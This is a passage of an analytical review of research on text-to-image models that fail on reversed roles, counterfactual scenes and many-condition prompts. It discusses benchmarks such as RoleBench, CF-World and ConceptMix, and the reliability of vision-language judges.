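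Language models now make such counts easier to check. *When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (2026) searched LAION-2B captions for two objects joined by a relation and used Qwen-8B to validate the matches. It found that both spatial relations and phrases that give a number of objects are scarce. That supports the premise of the rarity explanation, but the paper doesn't connect how often each relation appears to who does what in the images.

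### RoleBench and the bias score

Most newer models have secret training data, so researchers have to guess which scenes are common. In *Role Bias in Diffusion Models*, Malakouti and Kovashka built RoleBench around ten verbs: chasing, riding, throwing, holding, following, feeding, kissing, pulling, lifting and carrying. Each verb has one familiar scene, such as "a cat chasing a mouse", and its reverse. For each scene, they made 20 images from a short prompt and 20 from longer prompts that specified positions and poses, for a total of 800 images per model.

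They scored each image with VQAScore twice, once against the prompt and once against the prompt with the roles swapped:

$$\text{bias}=\text{VQAScore}(\text{image},\text{reversed prompt})-\text{VQAScore}(\text{image},\text{requested prompt})$$

A positive bias means that the image fits the swapped version better than the request, and a negative bias means the opposite. When SDXL (Stable Diffusion XL) drew the unusual scenes, its images scored an average of 56.6 for fit to the request and 79.7 for fit to the familiar, swapped version, a bias of 23.1. The other models showed the same tendency, which Malakouti and Kovashka named role collapse.

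| Model | Bias on familiar scenes | Bias on reversed scenes | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | −26.3 | +23.1 | −3.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | −29.3 | +17.2 | −12.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | −33.6 | +20.9 | −12.7 |
| AuraFlow 2 | −23.6 | +10.1 | −13.5 |
| DALL-E 3 | −27.7 | +16.0 | −11.7 |

Vision-language judges can favour familiar descriptions, as Ling and colleagues found, so a positive bias score might come partly from the judge. The sum of the two biases, which isn't part of the published results, helps with this problem. A model that ignored word order entirely would produce the same mix of images for both prompts, so its two biases would sum to zero however strongly the judge favoured one description. SDXL comes close to this, with a sum of −3.2. If it had drawn the reversed scenes as accurately as the familiar ones, and the judge favoured neither description, the sum would be about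 −53. The other four models respond somewhat more to word order, but are still much nearer to ignoring it than to getting it right.

With only one pair per verb and no significance tests, small differences between models mean little. The judge is also imprecise. In a check on DALL-E 3's images, the bias score had a correlation of 0.49 with human ratings, so it explains only about a quarter of the variation in those ratings. Some of the reversed scenes, such as a horse riding an astronaut, are also physically awkward.

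All five models date from 2023 or 2024, and newer models are much better at depicting ordinary actions. In *UniGenBench++* (2025), Google's Nano Banana Pro scores 94.05 out of 100 on actions that involve contact, compared with 51.79 for Stable Image Ultra. The benchmark has no separate score for reversed roles, so it can't show whether the bias has shrunk as much.

### Why a mouse can chase a boy

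Malakouti and Kovashka argue that rarity can't fully explain the failures, because the same models succeed on other scenes that are presumably rare. For example, "a mouse chasing a boy" and "a mouse chasing a cat" both put the mouse in an unusual role, and hardly anyone photographs either scene. But a cat chasing a mouse is a much more familiar image than a boy chasing a mouse. If the models can draw a mouse chasing a boy but not a mouse chasing a cat, the familiar cat-and-mouse picture is a likely cause.

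For each reversed scene, Malakouti and Kovashka had GPT-4o suggest several "intermediates", prompts that keep one participant in its unusual role and replace the other. The average bias on these prompts was −11.8 for DALL-E 3 and −7.7 for SDXL, which means the images generally fit the requested direction better than the swapped one.

This isn't strong evidence, because the intermediates weren't chosen to be as rare as the scenes they replace. GPT-4o was told to produce triads that are easy for image models to generate, and to prefer common interactions where possible. The list includes "dog chasing cat", "dog pulling sled" and "father kissing mother", none of which is rare. An average over such prompts can't show that models handle rare scenes well. "A mouse chasing a boy" is a better example, but nobody has counted how often it occurs in the training data.

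Another result from the same study fits the argument poorly. When the roles in the intermediates were swapped, producing prompts such as "a sled pulling a dog", DALL-E 3 still had a bias of −9.9. Although some of these prompts reverse a very common relationship, DALL-E 3 did not favor the common version on average. SDXL's bias was only −0.6. The prompts for both models spelled out the positions, which may have helped DALL-E 3 more because it is better at following long descriptions.

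Lovering and Pavlick's null result is about the narrower question of whether a more frequent reverse does more harm, since all their unseen triads had a reverse that occurred at least once. RoleBench contrasts scenes that have a famous reverse with scenes that mostly don't. Both results could hold if interference reaches full strength quickly, so that a thousand pictures of the familiar scene do no more harm than a hundred. Or interference may be limited to well-known pairs like cat and mouse, which a sample of ordinary triads would mostly miss. The two studies also used different models, and one used human judges while the other used an automatic one.

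The roles that words usually take could reconcile them in a third way. Cats usually do the chasing, so both animals are out of their usual roles in "a mouse chasing a cat", while only the mouse clearly is in "a mouse chasing a boy". A model that had learned what mice and cats each tend to do, but nothing about the two together, could fail on the first prompt and succeed on the second. Settling this would require comparing several prompts that have the same chaser, are equally rare and have equally typical roles, but whose reversed versions differ in frequency.

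### What ReBind changed

Malakouti and Kovashka tested their explanation by retraining SDXL on the intermediates, a method they call ReBind. DALL-E 3 drew 20 images for each one, and they kept only those with a negative bias. They then trained SDXL for 1,000 steps with LoRA, a technique that adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones alone. The training loss was

$$L=\lambda L_{\text{active}}+L_{\text{passive}}$$

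The active examples keep the target scene's unusual subject ("mouse chasing boy"), and the passive ones keep its unusual object ("dog chasing cat"). The weight on the active examples, $\lambda$, rose gradually during training to its final value. The target scene, a mouse chasing a cat, never appeared in training, so the model had to combine the chasing mouse from the active examples with the chased cat from the passive ones.

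| Version of SDXL | Match with the request | Match with the familiar reverse | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.6 | 79.7 | 23.1 |
| Trained directly on DALL-E 3 images of both directions | 70.1 | 85.1 | 14.7 |
| ReBind, $\lambda=1$ | 63.4 | 75.5 | 12.0 |
| ReBind, $\lambda=5$ | 57.9 | 65.8 | 7.9 |

The main result is a fall in bias from 23.1 to 7.9. The match with the requested scene rose by only 1.3 points, while the match with the familiar one fell by 13.9. More than nine-tenths of the improvement therefore came from images looking less like a cat chasing a mouse, rather than more like a mouse chasing a cat. The bias also stayed positive, so the average image still matched the familiar scene better than the requested one.

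Some images now matched neither description. Malakouti and Kovashka report fused objects, such as a cat with a mouse's tail, and a tendency to copy the style of the synthetic training images. ReBind also weakened performance on familiar scenes, where the bias went from −26.3 to −16.9. The two biases add up to −9.0 after ReBind, compared with −3.2 for the original SDXL. By this measure, the effect of word order grew by about 6 points rather than 15.

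The settings with a smaller fall in bias matched the request better. The match score was 63.4 with equal weights on active and passive examples, and 70.1 with direct training on both directions. Malakouti and Kovashka nevertheless call direct training ineffective because its images still defaulted to the familiar scene. They point out that DALL-E 3 tends to draw the familiar scene for both prompts, so many of the training images captioned "mouse chasing cat" probably showed a cat chasing a mouse. Training on correct pictures of the reversed scene would have been a much better test of whether rarity causes the failure.

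Human raters preferred ReBind's images to SDXL's in 69% of comparisons and to DALL-E 3's in 73%. The comparisons used only the three images with the highest VQAScore from each model for each prompt, and raters had to choose one of two, so these figures don't show how often ReBind's images were right. The comparisons didn't include "kissing" because some of the other models' images were potentially inappropriate.

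In another experiment, a single model was trained on intermediates for six verbs. Its bias on three target scenes with those verbs fell from 19.5 to 1.4, and this time the match with the request rose by 6.5 points. On "a baby feeding a woman" and "a baby kissing a mother", whose verbs were not in the training set, bias fell only from 38.3 to 36.4. The model had evidently learned something about particular verbs rather than a general rule about word order.

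Even if ReBind had succeeded completely, it wouldn't have proved that models fail because the reverse relationship is common. ReBind adds images of mice that chase and cats that flee, which makes both roles less rare, but it removes no images of cats chasing mice. The rarity and word-role explanations also predict an improvement.

### Defaults that nobody requested

Models may also add a relationship when the prompt names two objects without relating them. Kasaei and Rohban (2025), in *Hallucination as an Upper Bound*, call this relation hallucination. In their examples, "a man and a dog" may consistently produce a man walking a dog on a leash, "a woman and a laptop" may produce a woman typing, and "a child and a book" may produce a child reading.

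These images aren't wrong, since the man and the dog have to be doing something. A single image of a leashed dog therefore isn't evidence of a model's defaults, and Kasaei and Rohban don't report how often their examples occur. Someone could easily generate a hundred images for each of several prompts like "a cat and a mouse", count who chases whom, and check whether the pairs with lopsided counts are also the ones that fail when the prompt reverses the roles. This would measure a model's defaults without access to its training data or a guess at what the data contain.

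Models sometimes draw the usual object even when the prompt asks for a different one. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2024) found that Midjourney, DALL-E 3 and SDXL all failed to draw "a tea cup of iced coke" and tended to put the drink in a glass instead. Their explanation is that iced coke usually appears in a glass in the training images, so a glass replaces the cup even though the prompt doesn't mention one. They call this latent concept misalignment.

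The prompt "a tea cup of iced coke" helps to separate two causes of failure that reversed roles mix together, losing track of word order and favoring familiar images. A model asked for "a mouse chasing a cat" may draw a cat chasing a mouse for either reason, since both descriptions use the same words and the second scene is more familiar. Word order can't explain why a model draws the coke in a glass, because the prompt doesn't mention a glass. The familiar image of coke in a glass overrides the words "tea cup".

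To find more examples, Zhao and colleagues started from 50 pairs that people had identified and had GPT-3.5 suggest others, such as drinks in the wrong container. This gave 499 usable pairs. They generated four images from each of five prompts per pair, and people checked all 9,980 images. For 272 pairs, all 20 images were wrong. Zhao and colleagues classed 173 of these pairs as latent concept misalignment and the rest as more familiar failures. They did not count how often the pairs occur in captions, so the role of the training data is an assumption here as well.

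Their fix gives the model the prompt in stages. It starts with only the concept the model tends to leave out, here the tea cup, and switches to the full prompt partway through denoising. An automatic search adjusts the switching point until neither concept scores much higher than the other. With this method, SDXL produced at least one correct image for more than half of the 173 pairs, about as many as DALL-E 3 did with ordinary prompting.

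Part of that gain could be luck, because Zhao and colleagues had selected pairs with no successes. A model that gets a pair right 5% of the time will fail 20 times in a row in about 36% of cases ($0.95^{20}\approx 0.36$), and could still succeed on later attempts. But two other systems improved little on the same pairs, which suggests that luck played a small part. If so, SDXL could already draw many of these combinations despite the lack of training examples. In July 2024, Stable Diffusion 3 and new versions of DALL-E 3 and Midjourney still failed on the tea cup with a plain prompt. A more elaborate prompt from GPT-4 helped DALL-E 3, though not reliably.

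### Frequency and cause

Even counts from the training captions can't fully separate frequency from difficulty. A ball chasing a dog, for example, may be both rare and hard to draw because it is unclear how a ball could chase anything. If so, counts would correlate with ratings even if the counts themselves had no effect. Lovering and Pavlick acknowledge that whatever makes some triads frequent will affect more than the counts.

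Estimating a scene's frequency by proxy adds a further problem. Malakouti and Kovashka checked their choice of familiar scenes for RoleBench against the probabilities that a language model, Mistral-7B, assigned to the descriptions. The familiar version was more probable in 80% of cases, so the probabilities did not match their labels in the other 20%. In Google searches, the reversed version had on average 0.21 times as many results as the familiar one. Both measures have the same weakness as the GPT-3 likelihoods in Fu and colleagues' study, which is that they are based on text rather than pictures. An automatic judge is also likely to recognise plausible scenes more easily.

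Controlled training avoids much of this problem because the researcher chooses the training data. *Skews in the Phenomenon Space Hinder Generalization in Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) trained models on sets of images that differed in how completely and how evenly objects filled the available roles in spatial relations. Accuracy on new combinations rose as the sets became more complete and balanced. Imbalance in the images lowered accuracy more than equal imbalance in the captions. This is causal evidence that the distribution of roles affects accuracy, at least for positions such as above and below. But *Imbalance in Balance* (2025) cautions that such synthetic experiments are often small and use simple category labels instead of full prompts, so their results may not carry over to large text-to-image models.

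Balancing the data also doesn't separate the effects of rarity and interference if it adds rare arrangements and removes common ones at the same time. A better experiment would keep the number of pictures of mice chasing cats fixed and vary only the number of pictures of cats chasing mice. If the model got worse at drawing a mouse chasing a cat as the number of familiar pictures rose, interference from those pictures would be the cause.

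A model can also improve on relations without seeing each one. *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* (2026) examined models after reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for images that match their prompts. On 100 standard relation prompts, none of which appeared in that stage, the final score was 0.94 out of 1. Results on a second set were less clear, with 0.92 for the 32 prompts that had appeared and 0.82 for the 15 that hadn't. These were all ordinary relations, and the model may have seen similar scenes in its original training, so an unusual relation, such as a mouse chasing a cat, could still be harder.

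## Benchmarks of scenes that contradict the ordinary world

Some prompts ask for scenes that the laws of nature rule out, such as a person walking on the surface of a swimming pool, whereas a mouse chasing a cat is only unlikely. Prompts for impossible scenes should show how much a model depends on what it has seen in training. *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (Lei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CF-World, a benchmark of 1,091 such counterfactual ("CF") scenarios. The title refers to Bertrand Russell's turkey, which believes the farmer will always bring food because he always has, until he kills it for Thanksgiving.

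### One scenario, three prompts

Every scenario has three prompts for the same scene. One of them changes the melting point of water:

| Level | What the prompt gives | Example, in short |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | The scene under normal laws | A bottle of water at room temperature |
| Explicit | A changed law, the scene and the visible result | Water melts at 100 °C, so the water at room temperature should be ice |
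| Implicit | A changed law and the scene | Water melts at 100 °C; draw it at room temperature |

The explicit prompt describes what to draw, but with the implicit prompt the model must infer that the water is frozen. Lei and colleagues chose laws from middle-school physics, biology, chemistry, geography and sociology to avoid testing specialist knowledge. A language model, Gemini-3-Pro, wrote the prompts, and five of the authors checked them.

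Two vision-language models, Qwen3-VL-235B and Gemini-3-Pro, judged the images separately. They gave marks from 0 to 1 for image quality ($s_1$), for the feature that decides whether the image is right ($s_2$) and for the consistency of the rest of the scene ($s_3$). The score is a weighted average:

$$S=\frac{w_1s_1+w_2s_2+w_3s_3}{w_1+w_2+w_3}$$

The weight $w_1$ lies between 1 and 3, $w_2$ between 12 and 16, and $w_3$ between 7 and 9. With weights of 2, 14 and 8, a sharp picture of liquid water would score 2/24, or about 0.08, on the explicit prompt. If a model scores below 0.5 on the factual prompt, its explicit and implicit scores for that scenario become zero.

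The table gives the scores of five of the ten open models and all four closed ones.

| Model | Factual (Qwen) | Explicit (Qwen) | Implicit (Qwen) | Factual (Gemini) | Explicit (Gemini) | Implicit (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SANA 1.5 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| BAGEL | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.73 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| BAGEL-CoT | 0.88 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.26 |
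| Qwen-Image | 0.84 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.80 | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| FLUX.2-dev | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| Nano Banana | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| Seedream 5.0 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.61 |

Scored by Qwen, the ten open models average 0.81 on factual prompts, 0.35 on explicit ones and 0.22 on implicit ones. The closed models, from Google, OpenAI and ByteDance, average 0.93, 0.65 and 0.53. OpenAI has since released newer image models. Lei and colleagues ran the open models on the whole benchmark with five seeds, and no model's explicit score had a standard deviation above 0.023, so variation between seeds doesn't explain the drop in scores.

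BAGEL-CoT is the same model as BAGEL, except that it reasons in text before it draws. Lei and colleagues call the benefit marginal in their main discussion, but over five seeds the implicit score rose by about two-thirds, from 0.172 to 0.285. The explicit score rose slightly more in absolute terms, from 0.295 to 0.435, even though an explicit prompt leaves nothing to infer. So the reasoning probably helps at least partly by rewriting an awkward prompt as a clearer description of the picture. The closed products may do something similar without showing it, using a language model to work out, for example, that the water is frozen so that the image model doesn't have to.

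### The prior resistance rate

Lei and colleagues combine the first two levels into a "prior resistance rate":

$$\text{PRR}=\frac{\bar S_{\text{explicit}}}{\sqrt{\bar S_{\text{factual}}}}$$

The bars denote averages over all scenarios. For SANA 1.5, the formula gives $0.36/\sqrt{0.83}\approx 0.40$, and for Nano Banana Pro $0.67/\sqrt{0.95}\approx 0.69$. A plain ratio of the two scores would give a high score to a model that is equally bad at both levels. The square root reduces this problem because it makes the formula equal to the geometric mean of the explicit score and the plain ratio. A second measure, the "reasoning retention rate", applies the same formula to the implicit and explicit scores.

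The rate is only a heuristic, although its name suggests a share of cases in which a model resists its training prior. A model that scores 0.64 on both levels gets a rate of 0.80. So does a model that scores 1.00 and 0.80, even though its score falls by a fifth when the laws change. The rate also adds little to the explicit score, since the two rank the ten open models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.989. Lei and colleagues treat the three raw scores as their main results.

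### Whether strong priors get in the way

Qwen-Image did better than most open models on factual prompts but had a lower prior resistance rate than some weaker ones. Lei and colleagues take this as a sign of "prior lock-in". They argue that heavy reliance on training data ties a model's knowledge of the world too closely to how things usually look, so a stronger prior makes impossible scenes harder to draw.

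Part of this pattern comes from the formula, which divides by the factual score and so penalises a model for doing well on ordinary scenes. The formula doesn't explain all of it, because Qwen-Image's explicit score over five seeds was also lower than FLUX.2-dev's (0.338 against 0.425). But the pattern depends on the judge. With Gemini as the judge, only two open models, FLUX.2-dev and BAGEL-CoT, had a higher rate than Qwen-Image, and both also had higher factual scores.

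Models that are better at ordinary scenes are generally also better at impossible ones. Among the ten open models, five-seed average scores on factual and explicit prompts have a rank correlation of about 0.66, and the four closed models lead on both. The zero rule produces some of this correlation by lowering the explicit scores of models that fail the factual prompts. Still, the scores show no sign of the negative relationship that a general lock-in effect would produce.

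A factual score is a poor measure of a model's prior for the ordinary world, because a model can also score high by following prompts well. The failed images would be better evidence, since if the prior causes the failures, most of those on the melting-point prompt should show liquid water. CF-World's scores don't separate these failures from other errors, because a bottle of liquid water and a bottle of sand would both fail.

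### Rules, rare pairs and reworded nouns

Models could do worse on explicit prompts than on factual ones because the prompts are harder, rather than because the scenes contradict experience. An explicit prompt includes a law, which makes it longer and more abstract than a factual one. In the melting-point example, the picture itself is hardly strange, since anyone can photograph a bottle of ice. Lei and colleagues ran three further tests on the open models that help separate these explanations.

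| Test | Easier or original version | Altered version |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract symbols: normal rule, then altered rule | 0.38 (0.19 to 0.61) | 0.33 (0.07 to 0.53) |
| Two concepts: common pair, then rare pair | 0.97 (0.92 to 0.99) | 0.85 (0.80 to 0.90) |
| Explicit prompts: usual nouns, then descriptive phrases | 0.35 (0.29 to 0.43) | 0.38 (0.30 to 0.51) |

The figures are averages over the ten models, with the lowest and highest in brackets, and Qwen3-VL judged all the images.

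The symbol test has 198 prompts covering 33 rules. Each rule has one or two normal versions and four or five altered ones, such as gravity that pulls left, right or up. Simple symbols replace detailed scenes, so realistic rendering matters less. The models already scored poorly under the normal rules, and altering the rules lowered their scores by only 0.05 on average. Qwen-Image scored 0.40 on both versions. Low normal scores limit how far the models can drop, but they also kept a larger share of their normal score here, about 87%, compared with 43% between the factual and explicit levels of the main benchmark.

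This counts against lock-in as the main explanation for CF-World. If models have trouble applying written rules in general, they will fail on a prompt about a changed melting point whether or not the change contradicts their training data. Lei and colleagues also conclude from this test that contradicting a familiar fact isn't the only cause of failure. A more direct control would add a true law to the factual prompts, for example by stating that ice melts at 0 °C before asking for the bottle. Another control would drop the law from the explicit prompts and just ask for ice.

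For the second test, Lei and colleagues took 100 rare pairs from the collection that Zhao and colleagues had built around examples like iced coke in a tea cup. Gemini-3-Pro supplied a common pair to match each one and wrote all the prompts. Performance was 0.12 lower on the rare pairs, and every model did worse on them, so unfamiliar pairs are harder even when there is no rule to apply. But a score of 0.85 is high for pairs of this kind, since more than half of the original pairs had failed all 20 times in Zhao and colleagues' tests. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the prompts and scoring differ and the newer judge could give half marks for a slightly wrong relationship. Still, they suggest that current open models can usually combine two things that rarely occur together.

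The third test rewords the explicit prompts, keeping the changed law but replacing the names of the key objects or attributes in the outcome with descriptions. In the melting-point scenario, "ice" might become "a hard, translucent solid". Lei and colleagues call this de-nominalization. All ten models improved, though usually only slightly. FLUX.2-dev gained the most, from 0.42 to 0.51, while SANA 1.5, Janus-Pro-7B and BAGEL-CoT gained only 0.01, which is within the variation between seeds.

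The rewording test connects unusual scenes to the problem of paraphrase. If FLUX.2-dev draws a scene correctly from a description but not from a noun, it was able to draw the scene, and the original wording contributed to the failure. Lei and colleagues argue that a familiar noun leads the model to draw the object's usual appearance and surroundings, and that a description avoids this. But a description also gives the model more visual detail, which may explain the gain. Kamath and colleagues found that expanding a prompt can help even when the scene is ordinary. Keeping the noun and adding the same description would show which explanation is right.

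Lei and colleagues argue that rewording a prompt helps diffusion models because these models attach their priors to particular words. They argue that it doesn't help "unified" models, which interpret and generate images in one system, because their priors are held at a deeper level. Their results don't divide the models so clearly. Show-o2, a unified model, gained 0.05 from rewording, as much as the diffusion model Z-image, and two of the four diffusion models gained only 0.01 and 0.02.

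### The zero rule and the judges

Setting scores to zero after a failed factual prompt also lowers the explicit average. SANA 1.5 averaged 0.83 on factual prompts, so at most 34% of its factual images could have scored below 0.5, even if all the others were perfect. In that extreme case, its explicit average of 0.36 would rise to $0.36/0.66\approx 0.55$ on the remaining scenarios. Its factual score on those scenarios would be 1, so the drop would still be about 0.45.

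So the rule can't explain the drop between levels, but it may exaggerate the gap between models. For Nano Banana Pro, at most 10% of scenarios could have failed the factual level, and the same correction raises its explicit score only from 0.67 to 0.74. The threshold has some support from a test on 150 factual images, most of them borderline. A cutoff of 0.5 matched people's judgment of whether the main subject was recognisable 94% of the time, better than the other four cutoffs tried.

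The vision-language models that judge the images are a harder problem, because they can share the bias toward familiar scenes. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested five leading models of the time on altered images, such as a chicken with three legs or an Adidas-like logo with four stripes. The models answered every question about the unaltered images correctly but averaged 17.05% accuracy when counting in the altered ones. About 76% of their answers for the altered images were the familiar number.

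*Debias in Text, Believe Your Eyes* (2026) suggests that vision-language models often detect the unusual detail but answer according to what is typical. When three of these models got eight attempts at each question instead of one, the chance of at least one correct answer rose by 15 to 22 percentage points. This is weak evidence, since more attempts would also help a model that was guessing.

Each question in CF-World describes the expected feature, which shows the judges what to look for but can also lead them to accept wrong images. Hayes and colleagues found that vision-language models were more likely to approve an image when they could see the prompt behind it. Similarly, in preliminary tests, Qwen3-VL sometimes gave high marks to images that still looked ordinary. Lei and colleagues therefore instructed it to be adversarial on the explicit and implicit prompts, searching for flaws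 and marking any ambiguity harshly. On factual prompts, they instructed it to be balanced and tolerate minor flaws.

Scores would drop if the judge were stricter at the second level, even if the images were equally good. Gemini-3-Pro offers a partial check, because its instructions for impossible scenes were milder and allowed small defects. The open models fell from 0.74 to 0.32 under Gemini, a drop of 0.42 compared with 0.46 under Qwen, so the harsh wording of Qwen's instructions alone explains little of the drop. But Gemini's instructions also changed between levels and included a warning that models often draw the normal object. Nobody has published scores from a judge that used the same standard throughout.

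Lei and colleagues compared the judges with people by having annotators score 1,000 images, half from Nano Banana Pro and half from FLUX.2-dev. They sorted the scores into five bands and measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which counts larger disagreements more heavily. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Comparison | Qwen3-VL | Gemini-3-Pro |
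|---|---|---|
| All images | 0.760 | 0.706 |
| Factual prompts | 0.766 | 0.705 |
| Explicit prompts | 0.696 | 0.577 |
| Implicit prompts | 0.697 | 0.698 |
| Images from Nano Banana Pro | 0.736 | 0.835 |
| Images from FLUX.2-dev | 0.754 | 0.584 |

Both judges' ratings matched human ratings less closely than two people's ratings matched each other (0.85). Gemini is least reliable on explicit prompts, the level that matters most for the prior resistance rate. Its ratings also match people's much more closely on images from Nano Banana Pro, a model in the same Google family, though this doesn't prove favouritism. On explicit prompts, Gemini's scores exceeded Qwen's by about as much for GPT-Image-1.5 and Seedream 5.0 as for Nano Banana Pro.

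Agreement figures also don't show whether the judges scored images too high or too low. If people had given the explicit images higher marks than the judges did, the true drop would be smaller. Average human scores for each level would show whether this happened, but Lei and colleagues report only how closely the judges matched people. The ranking of the models is better supported, since the two judges' rankings on explicit prompts correlate at 0.938.

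### Unlikely relations and unlikely places

FineGRAIN, the benchmark from Hayes and colleagues, avoids the problem of biased judges by having a person label each image as right or wrong. None of its scenes have altered laws, but several of its categories contain unusual scenes. The five models it tests are Flux and four versions of Stable Diffusion, all released in 2023 or 2024.

| Category | A typical request | Correct images, lowest to highest model |
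|---|---|---|
| Background and foreground mismatch | A person working on a laptop in a jungle | 54% to 76% |
| Surreal | A tarantula in glasses taking an exam | 12% to 44% |
| Physics | A very soft ball hitting a wall at 1,000 miles per hour | 17% to 43% |
| Opposite of normal relation | A unicorn riding a man on the moon | 0% to 7% |

The percentages for opposite relations are based on 30 prompts, with one image per model for each prompt. People accepted only five of the 150 images: two each from Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5, one from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and none from the other two models. These successes are too few to compare the models, but the overall success rate is clearly low. This is consistent with older models' difficulty with RoleBench's reversed scenes.

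The models did far better with an unexpected place than with an unexpected relation. A person with a laptop looks much the same in a jungle as in an office, so the model can combine two familiar pictures. A unicorn riding a man requires poses that familiar pictures of unicorns and men don't supply. The rare pairs in CF-World fit this explanation, since open models also handled most of those. However, the categories in FineGRAIN aren't matched for difficulty. The full tarantula prompt also includes empty desks, a cartoon style and a hidden cheat sheet, and a model can get any of these wrong. Models also fail the physics prompts more often than not, even though those prompts follow normal laws, and the results were much the same for the normal rules in the symbol test.

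Hayes and colleagues also show how much evaluation depends on human labels. They built an automatic judge that asks a vision-language model a tailored question and has a language model compare the answer with the prompt. On prompts where at least one image model succeeded and at least one failed, this judge agreed with people 67.4% of the time, compared with 57.7% for VQAScore. On surreal prompts, their judge disagreed with people on more than half of the images.

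### Contradictions that only the model sees

A prompt can also conflict with a model's learned associations even when the scene it describes is possible. *Image Generation from Contextually Contradictory Prompts* (Huberman, Patashnik and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a butterfly in a bee's hive. The model associates butterflies with flowers, which conflict with the hive, much as other models associate iced coke with a glass. Formally, concept A contradicts concept B in this sense if the model associates A with a third concept C that is incompatible with B.

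Huberman and colleagues used three test sets: the 500 prompts of Whoops!, an existing collection of scenes that defy common sense; its 100 hardest prompts; and ContraBench, a new set of 40 contextual contradictions. GPT-4o rated the images from 1 to 5, and the researchers multiplied the ratings by 20, so scores range from 20 to 100. FLUX.1-dev averaged 78.85 on all of Whoops!, 44.3 on the hard subset and 57.16 on ContraBench. Stable Diffusion 3 averaged 82.63, 55.73 and 57.5. Prompts that defy common sense are therefore not always difficult for a 2024 model.

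Huberman and colleagues then changed the prompt during generation. For "a lion is doing a handstand", the model uses a prompt about a man doing a handstand for the first four of 50 steps, one about a man in a lion costume for the next two, and one about the lion from step 7 on. GPT-4o chooses the substitute prompts and when to switch. Switching prompts raised FLUX's score from 44.3 to 62.13 on the hard subset and from 57.16 to 66.16 on ContraBench, without changing the model's weights. In a separate study with 61 participants and 24 prompts, people judged the new images closer to the prompt than FLUX's in 81% of comparisons.

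FLUX could evidently draw some of the scenes it had been getting wrong, as with the staged prompts that Zhao and colleagues used. The method still failed on an upside-down bouquet in a vase and a glove with six fingers. Huberman and colleagues say such failures occur because text can't control some quantities and orientations in the underlying model.

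## Benchmarks of scenes with many objects and strict conditions

A prompt can be hard even when nothing in it contradicts experience. "Three pink pigs jumping over a sheep" sets five conditions: the number of pigs, their colour, the pigs themselves, the jump and the sheep. Kamath and colleagues call such conditions atoms and measure the complexity of a prompt in GenEval 2 by counting them. A prompt with few conditions can also be hard if they are strict. For example, a picture with any handful of dice satisfies "some dice on a table", but hardly any picture satisfies a request for 23 dice that add up to 131.

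### Why scores fall without interference

Suppose a model meets each condition with probability $p$, and meeting one condition has no effect on the others. The probability that an image meets all $n$ conditions is then

$$P=p^{\,n}$$

If a model meets each of ten conditions independently with probability $p=0.95$, it meets all ten with probability $0.95^{10}\approx 0.60$, so about four images in ten are wrong. At $p=0.90$ only 35% of images would be right, and at $p=0.80$ only 11%. A steep drop in accuracy on long prompts therefore doesn't show that the model handles each condition worse when the prompt is long.

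Interference, which the ratio $\rho$ measures for two relations, should make scores fall faster than $p^n$. For example, a third animal might take up the space where the second should go, or the model might wrongly apply "pink" to the sheep.

A model's average success rate is an imperfect substitute for $p$, because some conditions are harder than others. If a model gets objects right 99% of the time and positions right 60% of the time, the average is 79.5%. Squaring that gives 63%, but the model would get both right in only 59% of images. Differences between prompts have the opposite effect. If a model meets every condition on half of its ten-condition prompts, and each condition 90% of the time on the other half, it averages 95%. Raising that to the tenth power gives 60%, but the model would get about 67% of images fully right.

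### From two conditions to eight

*ConceptMix* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tested eight models on prompts that combine one object with $k$ extra concepts, where $k$ runs from 1 to 7. Each extra concept has a one-in-four chance of being another object. Otherwise it is a colour, number, shape, size, texture, style or spatial relation. GPT-4o turned each random set of concepts into a sentence, such as "A tiny elephant is positioned to the left of a tiny white broccoli", and later answered one yes-or-no question per concept about the image. Each model generated images for 300 prompts at each value of $k$.

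DALL-E 3 did best throughout. The table compares its results with two predictions from the formula, which aren't part of the published results.

| Conditions | Average share of conditions met | Images expected if the share stayed at 0.92 | Images expected from the actual share | Images with every condition met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
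| 8 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.06 | 0.08 |

As prompts add conditions, the share of DALL-E 3's images that are fully correct falls much faster than it would if the model met each condition as often as it does in the shortest prompts. Most of the extra drop occurs because the model meets each condition less often in longer prompts. Given that lower rate, the number of fully correct images is about what we would expect if meeting one condition had no effect on the chance of meeting the others.

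Harder conditions could explain part of the falling rate, but not all of it. Longer prompts also contain a smaller proportion of objects, which are easier to draw than positions or exact numbers. If the first object always appears, DALL-E 3 must get the extra concept right 84% of the time to average 0.92 over two conditions. If it did equally well on each of seven extra concepts, the average over eight conditions would be $(1+7\times 0.84)/8\approx 0.86$, and about 30% of images would be fully correct ($0.84^7\approx 0.30$). The actual figures were 0.71 and 8%. If the first object were sometimes missing, the extra concept's rate would have to be higher, and the gap would be larger.

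This is good evidence of interference, but the extra concepts weren't equally difficult at every level. Wu and colleagues redrew a combination if it had, for example, more colours than objects, but they didn't limit spatial relations in this way. Longer prompts may therefore contain more spatial relations, which are difficult even in the simplest prompts, where DALL-E 3 succeeded on only 61% of those with one. On the other hand, GPT-4o rejected more of the long prompts as impossible, mostly because of shapes. Shapes are also difficult for models, so these rejections may have made the remaining long prompts easier.

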